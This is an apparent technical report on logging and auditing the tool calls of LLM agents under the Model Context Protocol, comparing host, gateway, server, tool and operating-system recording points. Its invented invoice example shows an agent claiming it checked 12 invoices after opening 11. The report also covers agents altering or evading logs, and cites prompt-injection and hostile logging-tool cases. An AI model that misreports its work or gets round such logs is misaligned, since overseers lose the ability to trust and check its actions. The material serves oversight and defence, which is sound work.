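# Logging and Auditing the Tool Calls of LLM Agents

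## How an agent calls tools and who can record the call

A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An LLM agent combines a model with a program that runs it in a loop and acts on what it writes. This report calls that program the host, though many papers call it the harness. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and its arguments, such as a file-reading tool and the path of a file. The host receives the call and passes it on to the software that carries it out. The result is then added to the model's context, the text that the model receives at its next step. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the final message.

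An agent acts on the world through tool calls, so finding out later what it did requires a record of those calls. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while only 21% had a mature governance model for them. The survey describes agent logs as semi-structured. The logging software sets the fields, such as the type of event and the event that triggered it, and these are filled with free text during the run.

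Each tool call passes through several programs, which different parties may own. Any of these parties could keep a log, but each log would cover a different part of the run.

### A constructed example: twelve invoices

The rest of the report uses the following invented example. A company's agent must check 12 invoices against a ledger and email the result. The prompt lists the 12 file names but includes none of the invoices' contents. The agent's tools come from three servers, which are programs that offer tools to hosts. A file server runs on the same machine as the host, an outside vendor runs the ledger server, and the company runs the mail server on its own network.

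The model makes 21 calls: 11 file reads, 9 ledger queries and 1 email. The file reads open 11 of the 12 invoices, one each, but the agent says in its final message that it checked all 12. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent did not do according to the run's record.

The number of ledger queries doesn't show how many invoices the agent compared with the ledger, because the ledger tool in this example accepts a list of invoice numbers. If the agent opened eleven invoices and made nine queries, it might have skipped two comparisons, or it might have covered several invoices in one query. Only the query arguments show which invoices were covered.

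### The path of one call

The three servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for messages between hosts and tool servers. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and the current version dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the part of the specification that defines the roles, describes a separate client inside the host for each server, which exchanges messages with that server alone. The host in the invoice example therefore runs three clients.

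Before the first call, the host asks each server which tools it offers and combines the answers into one list for the model. Two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, so the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends distinguishing them, for instance by prefixing the name with a server identifier. The name in the model's request can then differ from the name the server receives.

**The model writes the request.** Model services generally keep no memory between requests, so the host sends the whole context each time. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, write the length of the N-th request as

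L<sub>N</sub> = S<sub>N</sub> + H<sub>N</sub> + p<sub>N</sub>

where S<sub>N</sub> is the system prompt with its tool descriptions, p<sub>N</sub> is the newest user prompt or tool result, and H<sub>N</sub> is the sum of all earlier prompts, results and model outputs. In their experiments of May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received on average 27,268 tokens (word fragments) per request and wrote 271.

Whoever operates the model could therefore record every tool call as the model wrote it and every result the host passed back, though most of the log would be repetition. The operator may be an outside provider or, with an open-weight model, the company itself. It can keep or share much less detail than this. Ding and colleagues also obtained 90 days of usage data from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, but the data contained only daily totals per model.

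**The host parses the request and decides what to do with it.** It finds the right client and may first ask a person for approval. If that person refuses, the call appears in the model's output but never reaches a server. Faults in the host can have the same effect. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes commands that the model requests but the harness does not dispatch, and terminal output that does not reach the model in full. Its system, RISEHARNESS, therefore keeps one trace of what the model received and wrote, and another of the arguments, return values and exceptions of selected functions inside the harness.

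The host's operator can see the most, because the full conversation and the traffic of all three clients pass through the host. Some hosts already record this kind of data. In *SCARVA* (2026), a system for analysing software supply chains, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code both emit monitoring messages in OpenTelemetry, an open standard format. The system exports tool names, arguments and outputs from these messages into one file, which a second agent uses to evaluate the first agent's work. If an open-source host lacks the records an investigator wants, the investigator can modify its code to add them. Ding and colleagues did this with Cline to log its exchanges with the models.

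**The client sends the request to the server.** MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a simple text format in which one program asks another to run a named function. One of the nine ledger queries could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 14,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_entries",
    "arguments": { "invoice_numbers": ["INV-07"] },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
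      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "invoice-agent", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match a response to its request. It does not reliably identify a tool call in a log, because the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids a sender to reuse an `id` only while the earlier request is still waiting for its response. One tool call can also produce two requests. If a server needs more information to finish, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client sends the call again under a different `id`.

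A gateway may sit between the host and the servers, where it forwards calls and can record them. The July 2026 version of the protocol requires HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, this lets gateways route and authorize calls without parsing the message body. The arguments normally stay in the body, so a gateway that logs only headers would record that the agent called `search_entries` but not which invoice it asked about. A network gateway also would not receive the 11 file reads, because the local file server exchanges messages directly with the host through input and output streams between two processes on the same machine.

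**The server receives the request and the tool acts.** The ledger vendor can record the query, its own answer and any credential sent with the request. It learns little else by design, because under the Model Context Protocol servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The vendor cannot tell from its own traffic that a file read came before the query or that an email followed. It also may not know that the nine queries belong together. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions, so requests are no longer linked unless the host adds a shared identifier.

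The server often relies on another system, such as the ledger's database or the company's mail system, that keeps its own log. These logs are the records made closest to where the call takes effect.

**The result returns to the model's context.** The ledger server answers under the same `id`:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 14,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "INV-07: 1,240.00 EUR, posted 2026-09-14" }
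    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

MCP has two ways to report failure. If the request is at fault, for example because it names an unknown tool, the server returns an `error` in place of a `result`. If the tool fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to `true`. A log that counts every `result` as a success would therefore record the second kind of failure as a success. MCP recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model but lets them withhold request errors, so the host's record can differ from the model's context for responses as well as for calls.

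If every party logged everything within its reach, the invoice run would leave these records:

| Who could write the record | Calls it could cover | What it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's operator | All 21 | Each request as the model wrote it, and the results that the host returned to the model |
| Company, in the host | All 21 | The conversation, and the messages that each client sent and received |
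| Company, at a network gateway | 10 | Ledger and mail messages, without the conversation |
| Company, in the file server | 11 | File paths and the contents returned |
| Vendor, in the ledger server | 9 | Queries, answers and the credential presented |
| Company, in the mail server | 1 | Recipient, text and the mail system's reply |

The next section compares these positions as places to put a log.

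### Three kinds of record

People use the word "log" loosely for a record that software makes as a call passes through it, for an entry the model chose to write, and sometimes for the model's own account of its work. All three can look alike on a screen, with a timestamp and a line of text, but they differ in whether software or the model wrote them and in what triggered the writing.

Software in the host, the gateway or the server runs whenever a call comes through, so it records the call without relying on the model to remember to do so. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of what agents write about their own work, relies on this property. The scaffold, another word for the host, records each file read, edit and shell command as the agent makes it. The study can then compare the agent's stated plan and closing report with a record the agent did not write.

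Such a record still contains text from the model. For example, the host's entry for the email in the invoice run would include the message body as an argument. If the agent wrote there that all 12 invoices match the ledger, the entry is good evidence that it sent that claim but no evidence that the claim is true.

In model-called logging, by contrast, the model creates each log entry by calling a tool. Suppose the company adds a fourth server with a tool named `log_step` and instructs the model to call it after each invoice. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can call them based on its own understanding of the task. An entry therefore exists only if the model makes the call, and it contains whatever the model writes. The host can record the call to `log_step` like any other, but that record proves only when the model wrote the entry and what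 it wrote.

A log line written by a tool's own code is easy to confuse with an entry the model writes by calling a logging tool. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation for Python developers, a book-search tool writes "Searching for 'dune'" to the server's terminal when a client calls it. The search code produces this line as it runs, and the client receives only the search result. MCP also had a feature named Logging, which sent clients log messages from servers, not entries written by the model. It has been deprecated since July 2026, and MCP's *Architecture overview* directs new servers to write to their standard error stream or use OpenTelemetry.

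The model's later account of its calls, usually in the final message, is its self-report. In the invoice run, this is the sentence claiming 12 checked invoices. The self-report may be accurate, but the model composes it from its context, and no mechanism ties it to the calls. It remains a self-report even if it is stored safely. A later section covers how often such accounts are accurate. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes an agent system with a detailed trace of requests, actions and results, and cautions that its own tracing does not turn the agent's judgment of itself into independent acceptance of the work.

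### The questions a log may have to answer

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case similar to the invoice example. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor then wants to know what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. For a single tool call, that means knowing which tool the agent called, with which arguments, on whose authority and with what effect.

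*What did the agent call?* In the invoice run, the list contains 21 calls, and the useful finding is that none of them opens the twelfth file. That finding is reliable only if the list is complete, because a missing entry looks exactly like a call that never took place. The list should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues extend their case with an agent that first tries to send a different email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record held only the query and the sent email, an auditor could not tell this run from one in which the first attempt went through.

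Nian and colleagues distinguish between an action that a log covers and one that an auditor can recover. A log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the call, but nobody can reconstruct what happened from it. The invoice auditor would have the same problem with nine entries that read only `search_entries`. Even with the arguments, someone has to decide what "checked" means, for example that the agent opened the invoice and queried the ledger for its number. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that anyone who makes a claim about an agent must set such a rule before reaching a verdict, and must also name the records that would settle the claim and who writes them.

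The request above identifies its sender as `invoice-agent`, but the sender fills in that field and the Model Context Protocol does not verify it. The specification warns against relying on it for security decisions. It is safer for the server to set the sender's identity. In the mail tool of *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of how agents handle private data, the server sets the sender's address and the tool has no argument for changing it, so an agent cannot pose as someone else. This establishes which account sent the invoice email, but not which employee started the run or who, if anyone, approved the message. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain from user to agent to tool to outside service, and a log that records only the last link identifies the executor but not who set the task.

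A tool's response may not show what effect the call had. A response with `isError` set to `false` means that the tool reported no error. For a file read, the returned text is practically the whole effect. An email has its effect elsewhere, and the mail server may return success as soon as it queues the message. The response can also go missing. *AgentEvolver* considers a process that stops after issuing an operation but before confirming the result, in which case recovery has to rely on evidence of the external effect. If the host in the invoice run crashed just after sending the email request, its log would contain a call without a response. The company would have to check the mail system's delivery log or ask the recipient to find out whether the email went out.

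## Choosing where to record: host, gateway, server or tool

The company in the invoice example runs the host, the file server and the mail server, so it can log calls in any of them. The ledger vendor can log only inside its own server. A network gateway could keep a further record, as could the operating system on either party's machines. These places differ in which calls reach them, how much of a call's effect they can record and who can switch off the recording.

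The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves open where to record tool calls. Its rules for tools recommend that clients log tool use for audit purposes, but they prescribe no format and don't require anyone to keep a log.

### Recording in the host

A host usually has one function that takes a parsed tool call and passes it to the right client. The host's owner can put the log there as a hook, which is code that runs every time a program reaches a certain point. In pseudocode:

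```
function dispatch(call, run):
    write_log("requested", run.id, call)
    if not approved(call):
        write_log("refused", run.id, call.id)
        return "The user refused this call."
    try:
        reply = client_for(call.tool).send(call)
    catch problem:                  # time-out, lost connection
        write_log("no reply", run.id, call.id, problem)
        return "The tool did not reply."
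    write_log(outcome(reply), run.id, call.id, reply)
    return reply
```

The function writes its first entry before anyone approves the call, so the log still includes calls that are refused or interrupted by a host crash.

Calls that get no reply need a different label from calls that failed. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients set a time limit on tool calls, and when the limit passes, the host's own software raises the error. If the mail server needs 40 seconds to send the invoice email but the host waits only 30, the server still sends the email, so a log entry that read "failed" would be wrong. The specification also advises developers to make these local errors clearly distinguishable from errors the server sent.

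This log would cover the 21 calls in the invoice run, as well as calls to tools built into the host, such as a shell, which involve no server.

The host's log doesn't cover what a tool does with a call. For INV-07, the host can record the amount that the vendor returned, but not whether the vendor's server read the live ledger or last night's copy. The log also omits calls made by other hosts. If a colleague's agent sends email through the same mail server, only that server's log will contain both agents' messages. Some model operators run certain tools themselves, commonly web search, and return the results along with the model's text. These calls bypass the dispatching function, so the host has to log them from the model's response.

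A log like this one would also miss any call that the model requested but the host failed to dispatch, as in the harness faults described earlier. If the host also saves the model's output before parsing it, an investigator can find these calls by comparing that output with the log.

Whoever operates the host controls the log. An agent with a shell might also be able to change it, if its user account can write to the log file. The host can guard against this by sending each entry to another machine as soon as the entry is complete.

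### Why a failed tool can arrive in a successful response

The `outcome` function in the code above has to check for both of MCP's ways of reporting failure. JSON-RPC, the message format, shows only whether the exchange of messages worked, so a ledger query with an impossible date produces an ordinary result with the failure marked inside it:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 15,
  "result": {
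    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Invalid date: 30 February does not exist." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

This design lets the model correct its own mistakes: a model that receives this text can repeat the query with a valid date. It can usually do little about a malformed message that its host produced. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, states that the model never sees protocol errors, although the specification lets the client decide whether to show them.

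Servers differ in whether they report an invalid argument as a protocol error or a tool error. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol specification listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool errors. According to the proposal that clarified the rule, this ambiguity led to inconsistent implementations. The current version treats an invalid argument as a tool error, but a server written to the older text may still return a protocol error. Comparing error counts between servers can therefore be misleading unless the log combines both types.

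The host can reduce each reply to a short label:

```
function outcome(reply):
    if "error" in reply:            return "protocol error"
    type = reply.result.resultType or "complete"
    if type is not "complete":      return type
    if reply.result.isError:        return "tool failed"
    return "no error reported"
```

Servers built for earlier versions of MCP don't send `resultType`, and under the specification, clients should treat a missing value as `complete`. A reply marked `input_required` keeps that label because the tool hasn't finished. The last label is deliberately weak because a tool's author may catch an exception and return the text "file not found" without setting `isError`. The log should therefore keep the reply as well as the label.

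### Hooks in coding agents

People who use a finished coding agent don't need to edit its dispatching function, because several products let them register their own scripts to run at set points. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 such events for Claude Code. Three of them are enough for a basic log of tool calls: `PreToolUse` fires before a call, `PostToolUse` after a call succeeds and `PostToolUseFailure` after a call fails. The following settings run one logging script at all three:

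```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{ "matcher": "*", "hooks": [
      { "type": "command", "command": "/opt/audit/log-call" }] }],
    "PostToolUse": [{ "matcher": "*", "hooks": [
      { "type": "command", "command": "/opt/audit/log-call" }] }],
    "PostToolUseFailure": [{ "matcher": "*", "hooks": [
      { "type": "command", "command": "/opt/audit/log-call" }] }]
  }
}
```

The asterisk selects every tool. A narrower pattern can miss calls. For example, a hook that matches only `Bash`, the usual shell tool, never fires on a Windows machine where the agent uses PowerShell. Registering both of the later events ensures that the script gets an `isError` reply, whichever event the reply triggers.

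Claude Code passes the script a JSON description of the call, including the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. For an MCP tool, the description sent before the call also includes the server's name and the source of its configuration. Tool calls by subagents (helper agents started by the main agent) trigger the same hooks and include the subagent's identifier. A hook can also send its data to a web address instead of a local script, so the entries can go straight to another machine.

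The hooks fire only for tool calls, and Claude Code can give the model a file without making a tool call. Suppose the employee in the invoice example had typed an `@` before each of the 12 file names. By default, Claude Code would insert the files' contents while building the prompt, and no `PreToolUse` hook would fire. An auditor who counted file reads would find none, although the model had received all 12 invoices. Administrators can turn this feature off or use a separate Claude Code event to log the prompt.

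A `PreToolUse` hook can also replace a call's arguments before the tool runs. If one script logs the call and another rewrites its arguments, the log may hold arguments that the tool never received. A company that uses both scripts should record the rewritten arguments too.

Codex has similar events with narrower coverage. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* described `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` as covering file edits, MCP calls and simple shell commands, but not web searches or other tools. A log built from these hooks could therefore lack some shell commands that the agent ran. Codex also fires `PostToolUse` after shell commands that end in an error, so the hook script has to check the result to determine whether the command succeeded.

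The two products also handle hook failures differently. If a `PreToolUse` hook in Codex returns a field that Codex doesn't support, Codex reports the fault and continues with the tool call. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook written as a callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK, its library for building agents, blocks the call if the hook times out. Someone who needs a record of every call will prefer blocking, although the agent will then stop working whenever its logger fails.

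Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed and trusted its definition. It prints a warning at startup, but in an unattended run the warning may go unread and the run would not be logged. Managed hooks, which an administrator installs centrally, don't need this review. Both Codex and Claude Code have them, and ordinary users can't disable them from their own settings.

Daniel Vaughan's *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026), a post on a personal site, reports that Codex hooks can run in the background and call MCP tools directly as of the 17 August version. With a background hook, the agent doesn't have to wait for the logger, but a tool can start before its log entry exists, so a crash at that moment could lose the entry.

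Cursor, another coding agent, also has hooks. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, describes the configuration as largely identical across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, though event and field names differ. Its Cursor example uses the `beforeShellExecution` event. A logger that used only this event would record shell commands but miss calls to the three MCP servers in the invoice example.

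Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export needs no scripts. According to Anthropic, it includes a structured record of each prompt, model request, request error and tool result. The export may shorten what it records. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, truncates any argument string longer than 512 characters and limits the whole set of arguments to about 4,000 characters. The invoice email could easily exceed 512 characters, and the missing part might contain the claim that 12 invoices were checked. The full text would then have to come from a hook or the mail server.

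### Recording at a gateway

To set up a gateway log, a company gives its hosts the gateway's address instead of each server's. The gateway saves a copy of each request, forwards it to the right server, then saves the reply and returns it to the host. Neither the hosts nor the servers need new code, and all records have the same format, so a gateway is attractive where many teams run different hosts.

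A gateway that merges several servers' tools into one list may rename them, as a host can. If it does, its log should record both names, such as `ledger.search_entries` and `search_entries`, because the host's log will contain the long name and the vendor's log the short one.

The gateway has to read the body of each message. MCP copies the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, and a server can also mark arguments for copying, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. The ledger tool takes a list of invoice numbers, so a header can't carry that list. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview of message transport also calls the body, rather than the headers, the source of truth. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway must decrypt it to read the body.

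Ordinary network monitoring has the same limitation. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn that agents can often evade software meant to stop data leaving a network, because it doesn't inspect the contents of JSON-RPC messages. Monitoring by HTTP status can also miss failed tool calls, because a reply with `isError` set to `true` normally arrives with status 200, the code for success.

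A single tool call can take several messages. If the connection breaks while a server is replying, the July 2026 version of MCP requires a client that wants the result to send the request again with a new identifier. If the call was to send an email, the gateway would record two requests although the model made only one, and the mail server might send the email twice. An optional extension for long-running tasks lets a server first return a handle, which is a reference to work in progress, and the client asks for the result later. A log that pairs each call with its first reply would contain the handle but not the result.

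The main gap is local servers, as with the 11 file reads. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) rules, the client starts a local server as a process on its own machine, writes requests to the process's standard input and reads replies from its standard output.

A small relay program can close the gap. The host starts the relay in place of the file server, and the relay starts the real server. Every message is a single line of text, so the relay only has to copy lines in both directions and save them. It must write nothing else to standard output, because the client expects only valid MCP messages there. However, the relay runs on the same machine as the agent, and anyone who can edit the host's configuration can remove it.

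Remote calls can bypass a gateway too. If a user adds the ledger server's direct address to the host, calls to that server no longer pass through the gateway and are missing from its log. Firewall rules prevent this by blocking direct connections to the servers. The gateway's log then belongs to whoever runs the network, which may be a different team from the one that runs the agent.

### Recording in the server

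A server's developer can wrap every tool in a function that logs the call before and after it runs:

```
function with_log(tool):
    return function(arguments, caller):
        entry = log.start(tool.name, arguments, caller)
        try:
            result = tool.run(arguments)
        catch problem:
            log.finish(entry, "tool crashed", problem)
            raise problem
        if result.isError:  log.finish(entry, "tool failed", result)
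        else:               log.finish(entry, "no error reported", result)
        return result

for each tool in server.tools:
    server.register(tool.name, with_log(tool))
```

The last two lines wrap every tool when the server starts, so developers who add a tool later don't have to remember to wrap it. The wrapper doesn't log requests for tools that don't exist, because those requests never reach a wrapped function. To record them, the developer also has to add logging where the server receives messages.

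Logging with an ordinary `print` statement can break a local server's connection, because the text goes to standard output along with the protocol messages. The server can write diagnostic text to standard error instead, but the client may ignore it. An audit log should therefore go to a file or log collector that the server's owner controls.

A server's log covers every host that uses the server. In the invoice example, the mail server's log would contain this agent's email and the emails of every other agent in the company. But the log still has the limits described earlier. The ledger vendor's nine entries are a complete record for its own tool, but they can't show that the agent skipped the twelfth invoice, because the vendor has no list of what the agent was supposed to check.

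A harmful sequence of calls can look harmless in one server's log. Shen and colleagues describe an incident from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, its text led the assistant to use another tool to take data from private repositories. If the two tools had been on different servers, one would have logged a read of a public file and the other a request from an authorized user's agent.

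Servers also have trouble telling callers apart. Over HTTP, a server can record the verified owner of the credential sent with a request. But MCP advises local servers to take credentials from their startup environment, so individual requests usually carry none. The open connection doesn't reliably identify the caller either, because a client may use it to send requests from unrelated conversations.

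The July 2026 changes to MCP also affect where a busy server's records are stored. Remote servers used to need a way to send all of one client's requests to the same machine. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement, they can now run behind a simple load balancer, which spreads requests over several copies of the server. The nine ledger queries could each reach a different copy, so the vendor needs to collect the copies' logs in one place.

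The server has better evidence than the host about cancelled calls, because a host that cancels a call receives no further messages about it. The server should stop work as soon as is practical, but by then the tool may have finished part of the job, and only server-side records can show how much.

### Recording inside a tool

The server wrapper records a tool's inputs and outputs, but not what the tool's code does in between. To record the tool's effects, a developer has to add logging code to the tool wherever it reads a file, changes a database or contacts another system.

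Suppose the file-reading tool returns at most 200 lines and one invoice has 540. The host and the server would both log a successful read. The tool itself could log that it returned 200 of 540 lines, which matters to an auditor deciding whether the agent checked that invoice. Similarly, the ledger tool could log the database query it ran and the number of rows it found, and the mail tool could log the mail system's ID for the message. An investigator can use that ID to find the message in the mail system's delivery log.

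Logging inside a tool has to be written for each tool, so a new tool has none until its developer adds it. Where several tools share code for database or network access, logging in that code covers all of them. The owner of a tool decides what it logs, so a company that buys tools from others can ask for this logging but can't add it.

### Recording by the operating system

The gap between a call and its effects is much larger with a shell tool. Suppose the invoice agent also had a shell and ran `python check.py`, a script that opens the invoices and uploads a summary. The host would log one call with that command, but the script could open any number of files and start other programs without another tool call.

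The operating system handles every program start, so it can also record programs that the script starts. On Linux, an administrator can set the kernel's audit system to log each program start with its arguments, its process ID and the ID of its parent process. An investigator can follow these IDs from `python check.py` down to a program such as `curl` and read the network destination in its arguments. If the agent runs under its own user account, the administrator can limit logging to that account.

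A log of program starts also misses some actions. The shell runs some commands itself, such as `echo` with its output directed to a file, without starting a new program. A running Python script can also read files and send data without starting another program. The audit system can log file access as well, which would show which of the 12 invoices the script opened, but ordinary programs open so many files that the log grows quickly. The kernel also has no record of why the agent ran a command or of what happens on a remote server.

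Claude Code offers a partial alternative for files. It can be set to list the files that a shell command changed in a Git repository and pass the list to the `PostToolUse` hook. The list stops at 200 files, omits files that Git ignores and doesn't cover commands that run in the background. Anthropic describes it as best effort and advises against using it to enforce a policy.

Operating-system logs can also record actions that involve no tool call. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in `mcp-remote`, a package that some hosts use to connect to remote servers. A malicious server could make the package run commands on the user's machine while the two were still arranging authorization. A hook on tool calls would have recorded nothing, but an audit rule for program starts would have logged any program the commands launched.

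The machine's administrator controls this record. An agent under an ordinary account can't switch it off, but an agent with administrator rights can.

### MCP's own log messages

MCP's Logging feature lets servers send messages to clients and is easy to mistake for an audit log. For example, the ledger server might warn that its database is slow while it answers a query. The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) gives each message a severity level, from `debug` to `emergency`, and lets the server add any other data.

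A client receives log messages only if it asks for them in the individual request, by naming the lowest severity it will accept. The server may then send some or none, and the client may show, filter or store them but doesn't have to. A missing message is therefore no evidence that a call didn't happen. The rules also forbid the messages to contain credentials or personal identifying information, so a server couldn't use them to copy every argument of every call.

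MCP's logging feature still works, but the version that deprecated it in July 2026 also removed `logging/setLevel`, which clients used to set the severity once for all later messages. A client that moves to the new version and still relies on this method will receive no log messages, because a server must not send them for a request that doesn't ask for them.

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed deprecating the feature, arguing that mature alternatives already existed and that it added more complexity than value. He promised that the messages themselves would not change during the transition. A separate proposal that took effect in the same version removed `logging/setLevel`, so someone who reads only Van Gent's document would miss that change.

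MCP could remove its logging feature as early as 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging* guide for PHP developers. Developers who switch to standard error or OpenTelemetry still have to decide who stores the output.

### The recording points compared

| Recording point | Calls it covers | What it misses | Who controls it | Work to add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Every call that the host dispatches, to any server or built-in tool | What happens inside tools; calls from other hosts | The host's operator | One hook per host |
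| Gateway | Calls from many hosts to many remote servers | Local servers without a relay; built-in tools; the conversation | Whoever runs the gateway | One service, plus rules that block direct connections |
| Server | Every client's calls to that server | Calls to other servers; the purpose of the run | The server's owner | One wrapper per server |
| Inside a tool | Calls to that tool, with the operations it carried out | Everything outside the tool | The tool's owner | New code for each tool or shared library |
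| Operating system | Programs that start on the machine, and file access if configured | Remote machines; the reason for an action | The machine's administrator | Audit rules on each machine |
| MCP log messages | Only requests that ask for messages, and only if the server sends any | Potentially everything | The server decides what to send, the client what to keep | Little, but MCP has deprecated them |

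A reader who owns the host should start with its log, the only one in the table that can cover the whole invoice run in order. It is also the quickest way to find that no call opens the twelfth file. If the host is a coding agent, managed hooks are the better choice because users can't disable them from their own settings. The owner should also store the prompt, so that files inserted into it don't look like skipped ones. An agent with a shell also needs operating-system recording. For actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, the owner should also keep the log of the system that carried them out.

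A reader who owns only a server should wrap all its tools with logging, then add log entries inside the tools that change something. For the ledger vendor, whose tool only reads, the wrapper may be enough. The vendor should require a separate credential for each customer, and preferably for each user, because the client's name in a request is unverified. It should also be careful what it promises customers, because its log can prove that a query for INV-07 arrived, and from whose account, but not that an agent finished its task.

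A company that runs many third-party servers can't add code to them and may not control all the hosts. Its best first step is a gateway that stores full message bodies, with a relay for each local server. The gateway should also save each server's list of tools. Shen and colleagues' catalogue includes the "rug pull", in which a server's behaviour changes after someone has audited it, and an auditor can use a saved list to find a changed description later. Clients may reuse a list for as long as the server allows, so the gateway may not receive a new one in every run and should keep each version with its date. A server could also change its code without changing its description. For tools where that would matter, the company needs evidence from the system the tool acts on, such as a bank's own list of payments.

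## Why a logging tool that the model must call misses calls

Someone who runs one server but can't change the host has no direct way to record calls to other people's servers. A workaround is model-called logging with a tool such as `log_step`, whose description tells the model to call it before every other tool. The model receives this instruction along with the other tool descriptions, so the host's code doesn't have to change. In Python, the tool could be this short:

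```python
@server.tool()
def log_step(server_name: str, tool_name: str, arguments: str) -> str:
    """Record a tool call. Call this before every other tool."""
    append_to_file(server_name, tool_name, arguments)
    return "Logged. Now call " + tool_name + "."
```

The function has no access to the host's messages to other servers, so it can't check whether the real call took place or whether `arguments` matches it.

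### Tenable's experiment

Tenable's *MCP Prompt Injection* (2025), a post from a security company, describes an attempt to log every tool call in this way. The host or the individual servers could have done the logging, but the author wanted to find out whether a tool could do it instead. The test used an example weather server and 5ire, a host that makes it easy to switch between models. The logging tool took as input the server's name, the name and description of the tool being logged, and the user's prompt. It saved these to a file and returned a thank-you message that named the tool to run next.

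Some models called the logging tool before other tools without difficulty, some did so sporadically, and others did so only when the author asked about it. In the recorded demonstration, one weather request produced two log entries, and the author didn't investigate why. The post is good evidence that the method's reliability depends on the model, but it doesn't say which models behaved in which way, and it gives no counts from which to estimate how often the method fails.

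The author used the same technique to build a tool meant to block a weather tool named `get_alerts` by instructing the model not to run it. The model followed the instruction only sometimes. A check in the host's dispatching function would have stopped the call every time.

### How the entries go wrong

Suppose the staff in the invoice example use a finished desktop host without hooks, so the company relies on `log_step`. A model that always logged as instructed would make 42 calls, with a logging call before each of the 21 real ones. In practice, the log could differ from the run in several ways.

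The model may skip the logging call and go straight from reading an invoice to querying the ledger. This raises no error, because the ledger query works without a log entry. A logging call can also fail because the model writes it in the wrong format. In *Log-To-Leak*, a study of hostile logging tools, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 wrote invalid tool calls on two of their five servers. On those two servers, it logged nothing and completed none of the tasks.

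Late entries are harder to notice. The model may send the email first and log it afterwards, or request both calls in one response, in which case the host may run them in either order. The timestamp then shows when the entry was written, not when the email was sent. If the run stops after the email is sent but before it is logged, the email has no entry.

Logging before the call, as the description instructs, can instead leave an entry for an email that nobody sent, because the model changed its mind or an employee refused to approve it. An entry written beforehand also can't contain the result of the call.

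Models can also combine several calls into one entry. After opening 11 files, the invoice agent might log only "read all invoices". This entry is false, and it omits the list of files, which would have shown that one was missing.

An entry for the right call may still contain the wrong arguments, because the model writes the arguments of `log_step` separately from those of the real call. A query for `["INV-07"]` might appear in the log as "looked up the seventh invoice", which a program can't easily match to the vendor's record. Hu and colleagues measured both missed calls and inaccurate entries for a single logging call at the end of each task. Excluding GPT-5's two format failures, agents given a simple request made that call in 38% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and server, and 73% to 92% of the logged fields were accurate. To count as accurate, the user's request had to be copied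 exactly, but a server response could be reworded if it was similar enough. These rates may not apply to a tool that needs an entry before every call.

The model can also invent an entry, or a detail within a real one. A required argument makes this more likely, because the model has to put something in it. If `log_step` required a start time, a model without a clock might supply a plausible one. Tenable's author saw a similar effect with a tool that asked for the system prompt, which contains the host's standing instructions to the model. GPT-4o supplied different text each time, and the author concluded that the model had probably made it up. The tool's code should therefore fill in whatever it can, including the time.

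A careful model or host may refuse the logging call because the tool's description looks like a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a model's context to change what the model does. An honest logging tool's description can contain the same instruction as a malicious one's, to copy the user's prompt and other servers' data to the tool's own server. This copying conflicts with MCP's aim of keeping servers isolated from one another, so a host has reason to suspect either tool. Hu and colleagues tested a detector that flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also flagged 85.53% of harmless ones. A host that relied on it would probably reject an honest logging tool along with most other tools.

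If the host asks the user to approve each call, the invoice run would produce up to 42 approval requests instead of 21, and a user who tires of them might start refusing the logging calls.

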